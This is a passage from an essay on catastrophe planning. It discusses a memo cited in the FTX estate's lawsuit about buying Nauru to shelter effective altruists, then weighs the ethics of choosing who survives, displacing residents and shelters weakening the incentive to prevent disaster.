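Outcome B came up in a lawsuit that the bankruptcy estate of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed against the company's former executives in July 2023. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to causes connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. According to Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s brother included on FTX Foundation memo about buying an island*, the lawsuit cited a memo about buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building a shelter there for an event in which "50%-99.99% of people die". The aim was to "ensure that most EAs [effective altruists] survive". The memo also mentioned a laboratory and "sensible regulation around human genetic enhancement".

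The lawsuit described the memo as "exchanged between" the founder's brother, Gabriel Bankman-Fried, and an officer of the FTX Foundation. Gabriel Bankman-Fried's lawyer said he had only received a link to it by email, and denied that he had written, requested, endorsed or forwarded it. The passages in the lawsuit don't establish that anyone seriously intended to buy the island.

People can plan for B without preferring it to A, just as they can put lifeboats on a ship without hoping it will sink. A refuge could even protect people who had no part in building it, if those inside later shared seeds, medicine and knowledge. But planning to save particular people raises the question of how to choose them, which can't be answered by counting 820,000 survivors. Sharing a philosophy is a poor qualification for rebuilding civilisation, and if everyone's life matters equally and no one's skills are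 essential, a lottery would be fairer than choosing people for their beliefs.

Nauru also has about 12,000 residents. A plan that moved them out to make room for people meant to found a better future would already be treating some people's lives as something to sacrifice. A shelter may also weaken its owners' interest in preventing the disaster. In B, a random person has a one-in-10,000 chance of surviving. Someone with a place in a good shelter might have a 90 percent chance, and so would have far less to fear from the catastrophe than almost everyone else.
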